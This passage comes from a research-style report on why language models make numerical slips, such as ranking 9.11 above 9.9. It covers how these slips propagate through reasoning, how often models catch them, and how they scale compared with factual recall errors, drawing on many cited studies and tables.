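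### 9.11 and 9.9

A decimal mistake became widely known in July 2024 after a Chinese television singing contest in which one singer received 13.8% of the online votes and another 13.11%. The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024) reported that some viewers thought 13.11 was the larger number and others suggested asking a chatbot. According to TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024), ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Kimi were wrong at first, while chatbots from Baidu and Tencent were right. By November, researchers were using the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 as an example of models failing at basic mathematics, as in *Number Cookbook* (2024).

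ChatGPT and Kimi gave the right answer once users explained that they meant the numerical value, so the question's ambiguity may have been part of the problem. In software versions and book sections, 9.11 does come after 9.9.

But models also made the mistake when they clearly treated the numbers as decimals. Ni attributes this to tokenization, because a model may split 9.11 into the tokens 9, a point and 11, and 9.9 into 9, a point and 9, and then compare 11 with 9. An answer from Qwen2.5-7B in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) compares 9.11 with 9.8 in this way: "Since 11 is greater than 8, .11 is greater than .8."

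This is a mistake about place value. The number .8 is 80 hundredths and .11 is 11 hundredths, but the model compares them as if .8 were 8 hundredths, which is ten times too small. The full number changes much less. Reading 9.8 as 9.08 gives a log error of only −0.03, so the mistake can reverse a comparison without looking like a magnitude error.

Ni's explanation is plausible but incomplete. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether 9.8 or 9.11 was bigger. The model was always wrong when the prompt was written as a question and answer, but always right when the same numbers appeared in a simpler format. It also correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12, 7.85 with 7.9 and 3.4 with 3.25 in both formats. If it had treated the digits after the point as whole numbers, it would have got all three wrong.

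Each of Sandoval's results for 9.8 and 9.11 comes from 1,000 trials, but the model was set to choose the most likely token every time. The trials therefore mostly repeated one another and are weaker evidence than 1,000 independent trials would be. Sandoval also reports repairing the mistake by changing the activity of certain attention heads. The repair worked for 9.8 and 9.11 but not for 10.9 and 10.11, so it doesn't explain decimal mistakes in general.

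Models still made similar mistakes in 2025. A user reported in the OpenAI forum discussion *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve* that a chat version of GPT-5 solved 5.9 = x + 5.11 about 45% of the time when the prompt was on one line, but only about 10% of the time when the same text was split across three lines. United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* describes a single trial in which GPT-5, inside Microsoft 365, answered −0.21 instead of 0.79 when asked to solve 10.9 = x + 10.11.

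That last answer probably has a different cause. If the model had read 10.9 as 10.09, it would have answered −0.02. Its answer is exactly 1 less than the correct one, which suggests that it handled the digits after the decimal point correctly and made its mistake in the whole numbers. Neither report is a systematic test or shows how often current models make such mistakes.

### What models know about a number's size

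A model can have information about the size of a number and still give the wrong answer. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time (guessing would give 50%). But probes trained on the same models' activations identified the larger number more than 90% of the time.

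The gap exists partly because the probes were trained on 8,000 pairs of numbers, while the models were given a single example in the prompt. Training the models on the same 8,000 pairs removed most of the gap.

| Model | Stated answer, one example | Stated answer after training | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 95.7% | 96.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 94.4% | 98.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 87.8% | 93.5% |
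| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 86.7% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 84.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 96.2% | 98.9% |

Mistral-7B and Llama 2, which had the two lowest scores, almost always chose the number in the same position, whatever its value, so their scores don't reflect a comparison of the numbers. When Yuchi and colleagues reversed the order of the numbers in the example, Llama 2 switched to the other position.

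Larger models did much better. GPT-4.1 was right 94.2% of the time with one example. When the two numbers were within about 7% of each other, its accuracy was only 75% to 85%, even with several examples.

These results apply only to pairs in different notations. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models compared them perfectly. This is consistent with the mistakes with 9.11, because the researchers chose numbers at random, and such pairs rarely have the same digits before the decimal point.

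Another probe estimated the size of each number separately. For Mistral-7B, its median error was 2.3% on the test questions and 19% on numbers in scientific papers. A typical estimate was precise enough to reveal a misplaced decimal point, which changes a number by a factor of ten or more. Some estimates for numbers in the papers were much worse.

But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. For whole numbers, *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found that representations of individual digits affect a model's answers more than representations of overall size do. This could be one reason a model writes a number of the wrong size even when a probe can read the right size from its activations.

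Better use of this information would help with misread notation, but not with the carpenter's boards, where Mistral got the number right and then attached the wrong unit. Yuchi and colleagues' probes measure numbers without their units.

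## What does one slip do to a longer chain of reasoning?

A slip in the middle of a calculation can reach the final answer unchanged, grow or make no difference, depending on what the later steps do with the number. The model may also detect it. In tests from 2026, reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, usually recovered from errors that researchers had planted in that working. They seem to correct far fewer of their own mistakes.

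### One wrong sum in a short problem

Suppose a theatre sells 147 tickets on Friday and 255 on Saturday at $20 each, and the two shows cost $5,000 to put on. A model misses a carry, writes 302 tickets instead of 402, and does everything else correctly.

| Step | Correct | After the slip | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets sold | 402 | 302 | −25% |
| Revenue | $8,040 | $6,040 | −25% |
| Profit | $3,040 | $1,040 | −66% |
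| Is the profit at least $1,000? | Yes | Yes | None |
| Is the profit at least $2,000? | Yes | No | Reversed |

Multiplying by a correct number leaves the percentage error as it was, so the revenue is also 25% too low. Subtracting the costs leaves the error at $2,000, but $2,000 is a much larger share of the profit than of the revenue. If a has a relative error of e and b is correct, the relative error of a − b is:

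e × a ÷ (a − b)

For the theatre, this gives an error in the profit of 24.9% × 8,040 ÷ 3,040 = 65.8%. If the shows had cost $8,000, the true profit would be $40 and the model's answer would be a loss of $1,960. Adding a correct number reduces the percentage error. If a $20,000 grant were added to the profit, the total would be only 9% too low.

Raising a number to a power multiplies its log error by the exponent, so cubing triples the error and taking a square root halves it. If 402 were the side of a cube-shaped tank in centimetres, the tank would hold 65.0 cubic metres, but a model that wrote 302 would get 27.5. The log error would grow from −0.124 to −0.373.

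A threshold can hide the slip. If the theatre extends its run whenever the profit reaches $1,000, it still makes the right decision, and nobody who sees only the decision can tell that the profit was wrong. If the threshold is $2,000, the theatre ends a run that should have continued because of the same slip. Even a tiny slip can reverse the decision if the true value is close enough to the threshold. Writing 403 tickets instead of 402 adds only $20 to the profit, but that is enough if the threshold is $3,050.

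One slip here produces three wrong numbers, so counting every wrong line would overstate how often the model miscalculates. For medical questions, Wang and colleagues avoided this by using step grading that records only the first step that fails.

### Slips planted in the working

In March 2026, *Fragile Thoughts* tested how 13 models continue a solution that already contains a slip. Each model received the first steps of a solution to a grade-school word problem and had to complete it. The researchers used 100 problems for each kind of change and compared accuracy after correct steps with accuracy after altered ones.

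To create arithmetic errors, a program replaced the result of one equation with a wrong number, such as 9 × 4 = 15. To create unit errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote a result in another unit, such as 8 × 30 minutes = 14,400 seconds instead of 240 minutes. The table shows the change in each model's accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Arithmetic | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 |
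| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −35 | −7 |
| Ministral 8B | −29 | −6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −25 | −20 |
| Mistral Large | −8 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | −8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −6 | −6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −5 | −5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4 | −3 |
| Qwen3 235B | −3 | −7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1 | −3 |
| **Average** | **−18.0** | **−8.6** |

On average, models lost twice as many points to arithmetic errors as to unit changes. The entire difference came from the first five models, which lost 41 points to arithmetic errors and 15 to unit changes. The other eight lost about 4 points to each. With only 100 problems per test, differences of a few points among those eight could easily be chance.

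The researchers conclude that arithmetic errors often make a model check the working, while unit errors "frequently cascade silently". They give examples but do not count how often each happened. The arithmetic examples differ in difficulty. Gemini 3 Flash flagged 40 − 7 = 89 as a typo, whereas GPT-4o-mini did not correct 42 + 14 = 54, which is off by only 2. A missed carry in real work can look more like the second error than the first.

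A bigger problem with the unit examples is that most of the planted quantities were correct. Eight sessions of 30 minutes do last 14,400 seconds. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 10,800 seconds as incorrect and replaced it with 180 minutes, which is the same length of time. In another, GPT-4o-mini worked out the required 160 minutes, then converted them to 9,600 seconds and gave that as its answer, although the question specified minutes. A model that doesn't comment on a correct quantity hasn't overlooked an error, so the test mainly measures whether the model returns to the unit the question needs.

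The researchers warn that many of the questions did not specify the unit of the answer. A question such as "How long will it take?" can be answered correctly in minutes or seconds, but the answer key contains only one number. Some of the 8.6-point loss may therefore come from correct answers being marked wrong. Planting "240 seconds" in place of "240 minutes" would be a better test, because the model would then have a false quantity to find.

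### Small risks in long tasks

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied how the risk of a slip accumulates over a long task that requires no planning. They gave each model a list of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

If errors are independent, as in the formula for close carries, and the model never corrects itself, it completes n steps with probability aⁿ, where a is its accuracy on one step. The number of steps at which its chance of success falls to s is:

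n = ln(s) ÷ ln(a)

A model with a step accuracy of 99% has an even chance of completing 69 steps correctly. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, but the model could do tasks ten times as long.

In practice, step accuracy fell as the chain got longer. The researchers tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out their working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. A model with constant step accuracy would fail that often only if its accuracy were about 95.5% or lower, and Qwen3-32B's was almost perfect at the start.

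Sinha and colleagues scored each update against the model's own previous total, so a model that was 10 too high and then added correctly got credit for the addition. An early error carried forward therefore does not by itself explain the decline. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, but they slowly got worse when they had to keep a running total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the same range of Qwen3 models on an easier total, a written counter that only went up by 1 each turn, and the counter stayed correct.

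Sinha and colleagues then tested whether earlier errors cause new ones. They replaced the model's previous answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free record, so length alone did them little harm, but they also got worse when the record contained errors. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations of text will follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

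So errors in separate turns are not independent, although Bie and colleagues found that carry errors within a single long addition roughly are.

Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models used their reasoning mode, even when every previous answer in the record was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. This may be because of their training, or because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns.

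Other remedies were less reliable. When the researchers told models to recheck the total at every turn, the Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of room for text, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check. Removing old turns from the input helped more, but it only works if the latest total contains everything the next step needs. It may also do harm when a model acts on the outside world, according to *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026). If a model has already entered the incorrect figure of 302 tickets in a spreadsheet, deleting the mistake from its record doesn't correct the spreadsheet.

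When they wrote out their working, some models from 2025 could complete very long sums in one go. The longest list that GPT-5 added correctly at least 80% of the time had 2,176 words, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula above, GPT-5 left one uncorrected slip in about 9,750 steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left one in about 540. The models may also have made slips that they corrected.

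### How many wrong answers in harder mathematics come from slips?

In harder mathematics, models misunderstand a problem or reason about it wrongly more often than they miscalculate. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida, September 2026) classifies 583 problems that Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, answered wrongly. The problems came from a test of 5,000, ranging from secondary school to early university level.

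| Error | Problems |
|---|---|
| Logic, such as using a theorem where it does not apply | 230 |
| Misunderstanding the problem | 185 |
| Arithmetic and algebra | 135 |
| Copying a correct result wrongly into the final answer | 37 |
| Wrong mathematical knowledge | 32 |
| No real error | 15 |

The 135 arithmetic and algebra errors consist of 61 wrong numerical calculations, 39 mistakes in rearranging formulas, 31 miscounts and 4 mistakes about the size or order of numbers. Yoshida and colleagues say that arithmetic and algebra account for 23.2% of all errors, but this is 135 divided by the number of problems, 583. Some problems belong to more than one category, so the counts for all the error categories add up to more than 583.

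If slips include only wrong calculations, copying errors and mistakes about size, they affected at most 102 of the 583 problems, or 17.5%. Some mistakes in rearranging formulas, such as a lost minus sign, may also be slips. Wrong calculations spoiled only about 1.2% of answers on the whole test. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers left out solutions longer than 1,024 tokens, and long solutions give a model more chances to slip.

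The slips can be very simple. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes a model that added 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 5 + 3 + 4 + 6 in one go and got 32 instead of 28. In other cases, a model counted a number twice or misread the unit of an intermediate result.

### How often do models catch their own slips?

Reasoning models are good at recovering from a planted error in a problem they can otherwise solve. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, using 600 competition problems that nine open models had all solved. They cut off each model's own working at one of five points, added a wrong step and let the model continue eight times. Most models still got the right answer in a majority of attempts on nearly every problem. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst.

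Recovery made the working longer, by 9% to 32% for eight of the models and by 390% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The models often reacted to the error by expressing doubt, with words such as "wait". When the researchers paraphrased the earlier working without changing its meaning, the models expressed less doubt and got fewer answers right. Expressing doubt therefore seems to help, though paraphrasing may have changed other things too.

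A model can also give the right answer without correcting its working. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the working of four open models. On grade-school problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models explicitly corrected the error less than 6% of the time. But in 55% to 78% of cases, their working ended with a wrong result and their final answer was still right. In one example, the working ends with $20, but the model correctly answers $18. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected errors more often, in 42.7% of cases on these problems and 81.9% on harder ones.

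The models recovered from their own mistakes much less often than from planted ones. Phan and colleagues report that wrong working was followed by a right answer in at most 1.9% of all problems, but most of the problems had no error to correct. When the working ended in a wrong result, the models still gave the right answer 0% to 11% of the time. The comparison favors planted errors, because a model that gets a problem wrong without interference may not know how to solve it. The figures also leave out any slip that a model corrected before the end of its working.

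Other studies of reasoning models had similar results. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight models did after first reaching an answer. More than 90% of their further checks left the answer unchanged, and mostly fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The checks took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 checked its finished answers and corrected only five wrong ones, all by changing the formatting. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million chains of reasoning and found that models rarely changed their approach midway and seldom benefited when they did.

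These results are consistent with models catching more than 2% of their slips. Many first answers are already right, so checking can't improve them. A model may also fix a wrong sum on the next line, before it reaches a first answer, and none of these three studies would count that as a corrected answer.

Models may overlook a slip partly because it appears in their own text. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, and tested 14 open models without reasoning training. On average, for every 100 errors a model corrected in the user's message, it corrected only about 35 in its own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of this gap, so the models could correct these errors but usually didn't. The effect was smaller with real mistakes. When Tsui took errors that models had left uncorrected and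 presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4% to 11%.

The models in *Fragile Thoughts* treated the planted steps as a partial solution that someone had given them, so they might have caught fewer of the same errors in their own working.

Reasoning training does not help with every kind of error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), reasoning models detected faults in their tools 9.3 percentage points less often than similar models without that training. The reasoning models changed their next action more often but recovered no better.

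After correcting an error, a model also has to fix whatever followed from it. *SecondChance* (2026), which tests how AI agents recover from mistakes in their tasks, counts corrections and full recoveries separately. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of cases on its own and in 27% with a repair plan. In one of the test environments, Llama 3.3 70B corrected 26% of the errors with a plan but never fully recovered. These errors were not numerical slips, but numerical slips require the same kind of repair. After changing 302 tickets back to 402, a model still has to recalculate the revenue and the profit, and reconsider whether to extend the run.

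## Do numerical slips shrink with scale as factual errors do?

Numerical slips probably become rarer in larger models, but they follow a different pattern from factual errors. Factual recall depends mostly on a model's size and on how often the topic comes up in its training data, while accuracy in arithmetic depends heavily on the length of the calculation and can improve more with a better prompt than with a stronger model. This comparison is indirect because the evidence comes from separate experiments on mostly different models.

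### Recalling facts

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with about 8.6 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. A program looked up each of the 8,913 references and compared its title, authors, year and other details with the real record. The researchers combined this result with a relevance rating to produce a quality score between 0 and 1.

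They then fitted a formula to the results of 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of published works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in the training data. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a sigmoid, a curve that rises from near 0 and levels off near 1. The table shows the formula's predictions for three model sizes.

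| Works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

By this formula, making a model ten times larger compensates for a topic being about 1,600 times rarer. Smith and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of signal and noise. A model has to store more facts than it has separate directions to store them in, so the facts interfere with one another. A larger model has less of this noise, and a fact that comes up often has a stronger signal.

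Rare topics remain difficult even for large models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and was the largest model tested, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. The researchers estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. The rounded numbers in their published formula give about 33 trillion, which is still some 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

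Size and topic frequency together explain 60% of the variation in the scores, and size alone explains 42%. Some of the rest must come from training, because Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61 and the newer Llama 3.3 70B, which is the same size, scored 0.45. One of the researchers co-founded the company that makes the checking program, but the other four compared the program with human reviewers and found that it never accepted an invented reference as real.

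These models differ in more than size, so the test can't prove that size causes better recall. Experiments that train models from scratch are better evidence. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024), Lu, Li and colleagues taught small models facts from a table of companies, and the number of facts a model could hold rose in proportion to its size. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that larger models also memorise meaningless sequences better, so their advantage does not depend on finding patterns in the data.

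Lu and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all 15 billion facts in Wikidata, a public database. DeepSeek V4 Pro is already larger. But they assumed that the model would be trained on every fact 100 times, whereas models usually go through their training text about once, and they extrapolated from models with at most half a billion parameters.

### Carrying out a calculation

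In a long addition, each step requires only a few digits, but a model also gives some weight to digits that don't matter. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that these small disturbances add up as the task gets longer, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. From this they derive a formula for the chance that the whole answer is right:

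accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) ÷ Γ(q/2)

Here c is the length of the task, such as the number of digits, r is a noise rate, and q is the number of directions in which the noise can push the answer, which is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and γ is its incomplete version. The ratio is the probability that a random error with q independent parts stays below the threshold.

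When q is 2, the formula becomes much simpler:

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

Suppose r is 0.001. For a length of 10 digits, rc² is 0.1, so the accuracy is 1 − e⁻¹⁰, or 99.995%. The table compares this formula with one that assumes a constant risk of error at each digit, like the earlier formula for close carries. The constant risk is 1.8%, chosen so that both formulas give an accuracy of 50% at about 38 digits.

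| Length | Accumulating noise | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.995% | 83% |
| 30 | 67% | 58% |
| 100 | 10% | 16% |

When noise accumulates, a model can be almost perfect on short tasks and unreliable on tasks three times as long, which a test on 10-digit numbers would not reveal. Doubling the length a model can handle requires cutting the noise rate to a quarter, because the effect of the noise grows with the square of the length. If the risk of error were instead small and constant at each step, halving it would be enough.

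Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including addition, multiplication, reversing a list and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which could reason before answering but were told not to write code. The formula fitted most of the results well, but r and q had to be chosen separately for each model and task.

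Noise rates are hard to interpret by themselves and can't be compared directly when q differs. The next table therefore shows the length at which each model would be right half the time, calculated from the fitted r and q. For multiplication, the length is the number of digits in the number that the model multiplies by 7,869.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
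| Reversing a list | 67 items | 72 items | 174 items |
| Ordinary addition | 20 digits | 19 digits | Formula fails |
| Addition with prescribed steps | 27 digits | 36 digits | 46 digits |
| Long multiplication | 8 digits | 8 digits | 12 digits |
| Multiplication using polynomials | 17 digits | Not tested | Not tested |

The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition at all. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would make its errors erratic. They wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split both numbers into digits, reverse them, add them in pairs, carry, and reverse the result. With these instructions, Pro's accuracy followed the formula.

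This recovery supports their explanation, but the fitted value of q, the number of directions, was only 0.56. A value below one makes little sense, so the formula may fit this curve without describing its cause.

The squared length is also uncertain, because a version of the formula with c in place of c² fitted the results equally well on average. The researchers preferred c² because it gave smaller values of q, which were easier to interpret. They report, however, that a constant risk per token fits poorly, whereas Bie and colleagues found that carry errors were roughly independent. Both findings could be right, because Bie and colleagues asked for the answer alone.

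### Facts that can't be worked out

The two formulas differ partly because some answers can be calculated and others can't. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts, but anyone who knows how to add can find the sum of two numbers they have never seen before. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a model can't have memorised more than a tiny fraction of their sums.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) formalize this distinction mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They call facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, arbitrary facts. Their main result uses the share of these that appear exactly once in the training data. If many appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and a model that answers questions about those missing facts has to guess.

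For a model fresh from its first stage of training, on a large body of text, the error rate on such facts is almost certainly at least:

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts that appear once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match reality. Suppose that the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays and that 20% of them appear only once. There are 364 wrong dates for each person. If δ is zero, the model will be wrong at least 18% of the time:

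0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18

The formula does not include the number of parameters. This is consistent with the finding by Smith and colleagues that larger models recall more, because a larger model helps with facts that a smaller one learned too weakly, but not with facts that were never in the training data. The limit also applies only to models that answer even when they don't know, and later training can teach a model to say that it doesn't know.

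Arithmetic has no such limit. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) concludes that there is no statistical reason why training on text should lead to errors in calculations. Models still make such errors, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to poor models, meaning models that cannot represent the right method or have not learned it well.

For example, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model of the same size, spelled out the word and correctly found one D.

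### What reduces each type of error

The same two models show that reasoning affects recall differently from letter counting. R1 was better than V3 at counting letters but worse at recalling publications, scoring 0.63 to V3's 0.75 in the test of scholarly references. The two models also had different training, which may explain part of the gap.

The Qwen3 models allow a cleaner comparison because the same model can run with or without reasoning. When Smith and colleagues switched reasoning on, the 8-billion-parameter version's score rose from 0.05 to 0.11, but the scores of the two larger versions fell, from 0.23 to 0.17 and from 0.29 to 0.21. Reasoning therefore did not reliably improve recall, although it clearly helped Gemini 3 with long numbers in Ni's test.

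| Change | False facts | Wrong calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Fewer errors, with a formula that predicts the average | Probably fewer errors, but no formula |
| More frequent in training | Fewer errors | Probably fewer errors, because the model learns the method better |
| More reasoning | No reliable benefit | Often far fewer errors on long calculations |
| Better prompt | Helps mainly if it supplies the fact | Can greatly increase the length a model can handle |

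Reasoning can let a model work out an answer, but it can't supply a publication date the model never learned. It might still help a model recall a fact it half remembers or notice that it is guessing. The test on scholarly references is a poor check of this, because its prompt asked for ten references and allowed no comments, so a model couldn't say it was unsure.

A prompt can help a model multiply longer numbers without adding any knowledge. Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to treat each number as a polynomial, so that 34 became 3x + 4. The model then multiplied the polynomials and turned the result back into a number. Writing numbers this way labels each digit with its place value, which should make the right digit easier for the model to find. The prompt raised the length Flash could handle from 8 digits to 17, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 12 with ordinary long multiplication.

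There is less evidence about how model size affects calculation. Raju and Netrapalli did not vary size, and Google has not published the sizes of the two Gemini models. Qwen3-32B, the largest of the seven models that Sinha and colleagues asked to keep a running total, did best. This suggests that size helps, but does not give a formula for how much.

Larger models may make fewer numerical slips because they can learn rarer skills. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the open model OLMo with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They mixed invented tasks into the training text at controlled frequencies, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones.

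A simplified model in the same study shows how this could happen. A network has room for a limited number of features, and it keeps those with the highest value of:

frequency of the task × benefit of the feature

Suppose that a common task makes up 95% of the training data and a rare one 5%. The first feature for each task has a benefit of 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9, and so on. Weighted by each task's share of the data, the common task's first five features are worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's first feature is worth 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore uses them all for the common task, while one with room for five also learns the rare task's first feature.

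Huang and colleagues also saw small networks briefly learn a rare task and then lose it as they trained on common tasks. Larger networks kept more of what they had learned between examples of the rare task.

Calculation errors may therefore have two sources that respond differently to scale. If a model has never properly learned a method, such as how to multiply long numbers, a larger model or more examples should help, much as they do with facts. If it has learned the method but loses track of digits, the length of the task and the layout of the numbers matter more. The formula for accumulating noise describes only the second problem, and the failure with Gemini 2.5 Pro shows what can happen when a model doesn't use one method consistently.

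### Does arithmetic use the same weights as memory?

A model may recall the answer to an arithmetic problem instead of calculating it. For example, it may have memorised that 7 × 8 is 56, as most people have. If models do much of their arithmetic this way, their accuracy could depend on model size and on how often a problem appears in the training data, as it does for other facts.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for weights that a model uses only for narrow purposes. They estimated how much a small change to the weights in a given direction would worsen the model's predictions, averaged over a large amount of text. Directions that matter for only a few texts have a smaller average effect than those that matter for many.

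The researchers then removed the directions with small average effects from three layers of OLMo-2 7B. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept.

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting training text | 3–16% |

Arithmetic suffered even more than factual recall, while logic was almost unaffected. One problem asked for the total number of sheep in three cities. Both the original and the altered model correctly worked out the number in each city and wrote 20 + 80 + 160. The original then correctly answered 260, but the altered model answered 220. Removing weights that also affect memory had created what this report defines as a pure arithmetic error.

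The model's accuracy fell most on rarer facts. It hardly changed for common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the names of companies' chief executives. This fits the finding that rare facts have a weak signal.

But the experiment doesn't show that arithmetic is memorised. Merullo and colleagues point out that the weights they removed could contain precise mechanisms for calculating, such as the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. Arithmetic and recall could also depend on different weights within the part that was removed. And the same damage to a model may affect sums more than logic questions, because a single wrong digit makes a sum wrong, while many logic questions have only two possible answers.

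Other experiments suggest that models use both memory and calculation. In *MatheMagic* (2025), Qwen2.5 models received examples of arithmetic with changed rules but often gave the answer that was correct under the normal rules. The 32-billion-parameter version adapted better than smaller ones, though not completely. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained a model on data in which 5% of the answers were wrong. For those questions, the model's early layers produced the correct answer, and later layers replaced it with the memorised wrong answer.

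A model can also memorise numbers that it could easily calculate. Lu and colleagues trained small models on the longitudes of companies and the differences between pairs of those longitudes, which the models could have found by subtracting. But learning the differences took up as much capacity as learning differences between unrelated companies, so the models seem to have stored them as separate facts.

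The distinction between arbitrary facts and calculations therefore applies to the questions, not to how models answer them. Short, common calculations may behave more like facts. In long ones, a model may still recall the sums of single digits, but it has to combine them correctly, and the length of the task becomes the main difficulty.

### Both errors in the same models

Nobody seems to have measured numerical slips and factual errors together across several sizes of full-scale language model. The closest experiment, in *Too Big to Think* (Barron and White, 2025), used tiny networks with between about 1,500 and 10.6 million parameters. One set learned to add and subtract single digits from training data that left out every problem combining 5 and 7. Another set learned 50 capital cities.

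| Parameters in the arithmetic test | Problems seen in training | Problems left out | Capital cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 100% | 40 of 40 | 8.2% |
| 5,260 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

Taken at face value, the results show that larger networks were worse at calculation and better at memorisation. The smallest network had too little room to memorise every problem, so it had to find a pattern, which also worked for the missing problems. The larger ones could memorise every problem they were trained on, so they didn't need a pattern. When the researchers trained networks on both tasks at once, none solved the missing problems.

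This is weak evidence about real language models. The 40 attempts were ten at each of only four problems (5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5). The smallest network hadn't learned to add in general either, since it got none of the new additions right when Barron and White tested it on numbers up to 19. Large language models are trained on far more varied arithmetic, which they can't simply memorise, so size may affect them differently.

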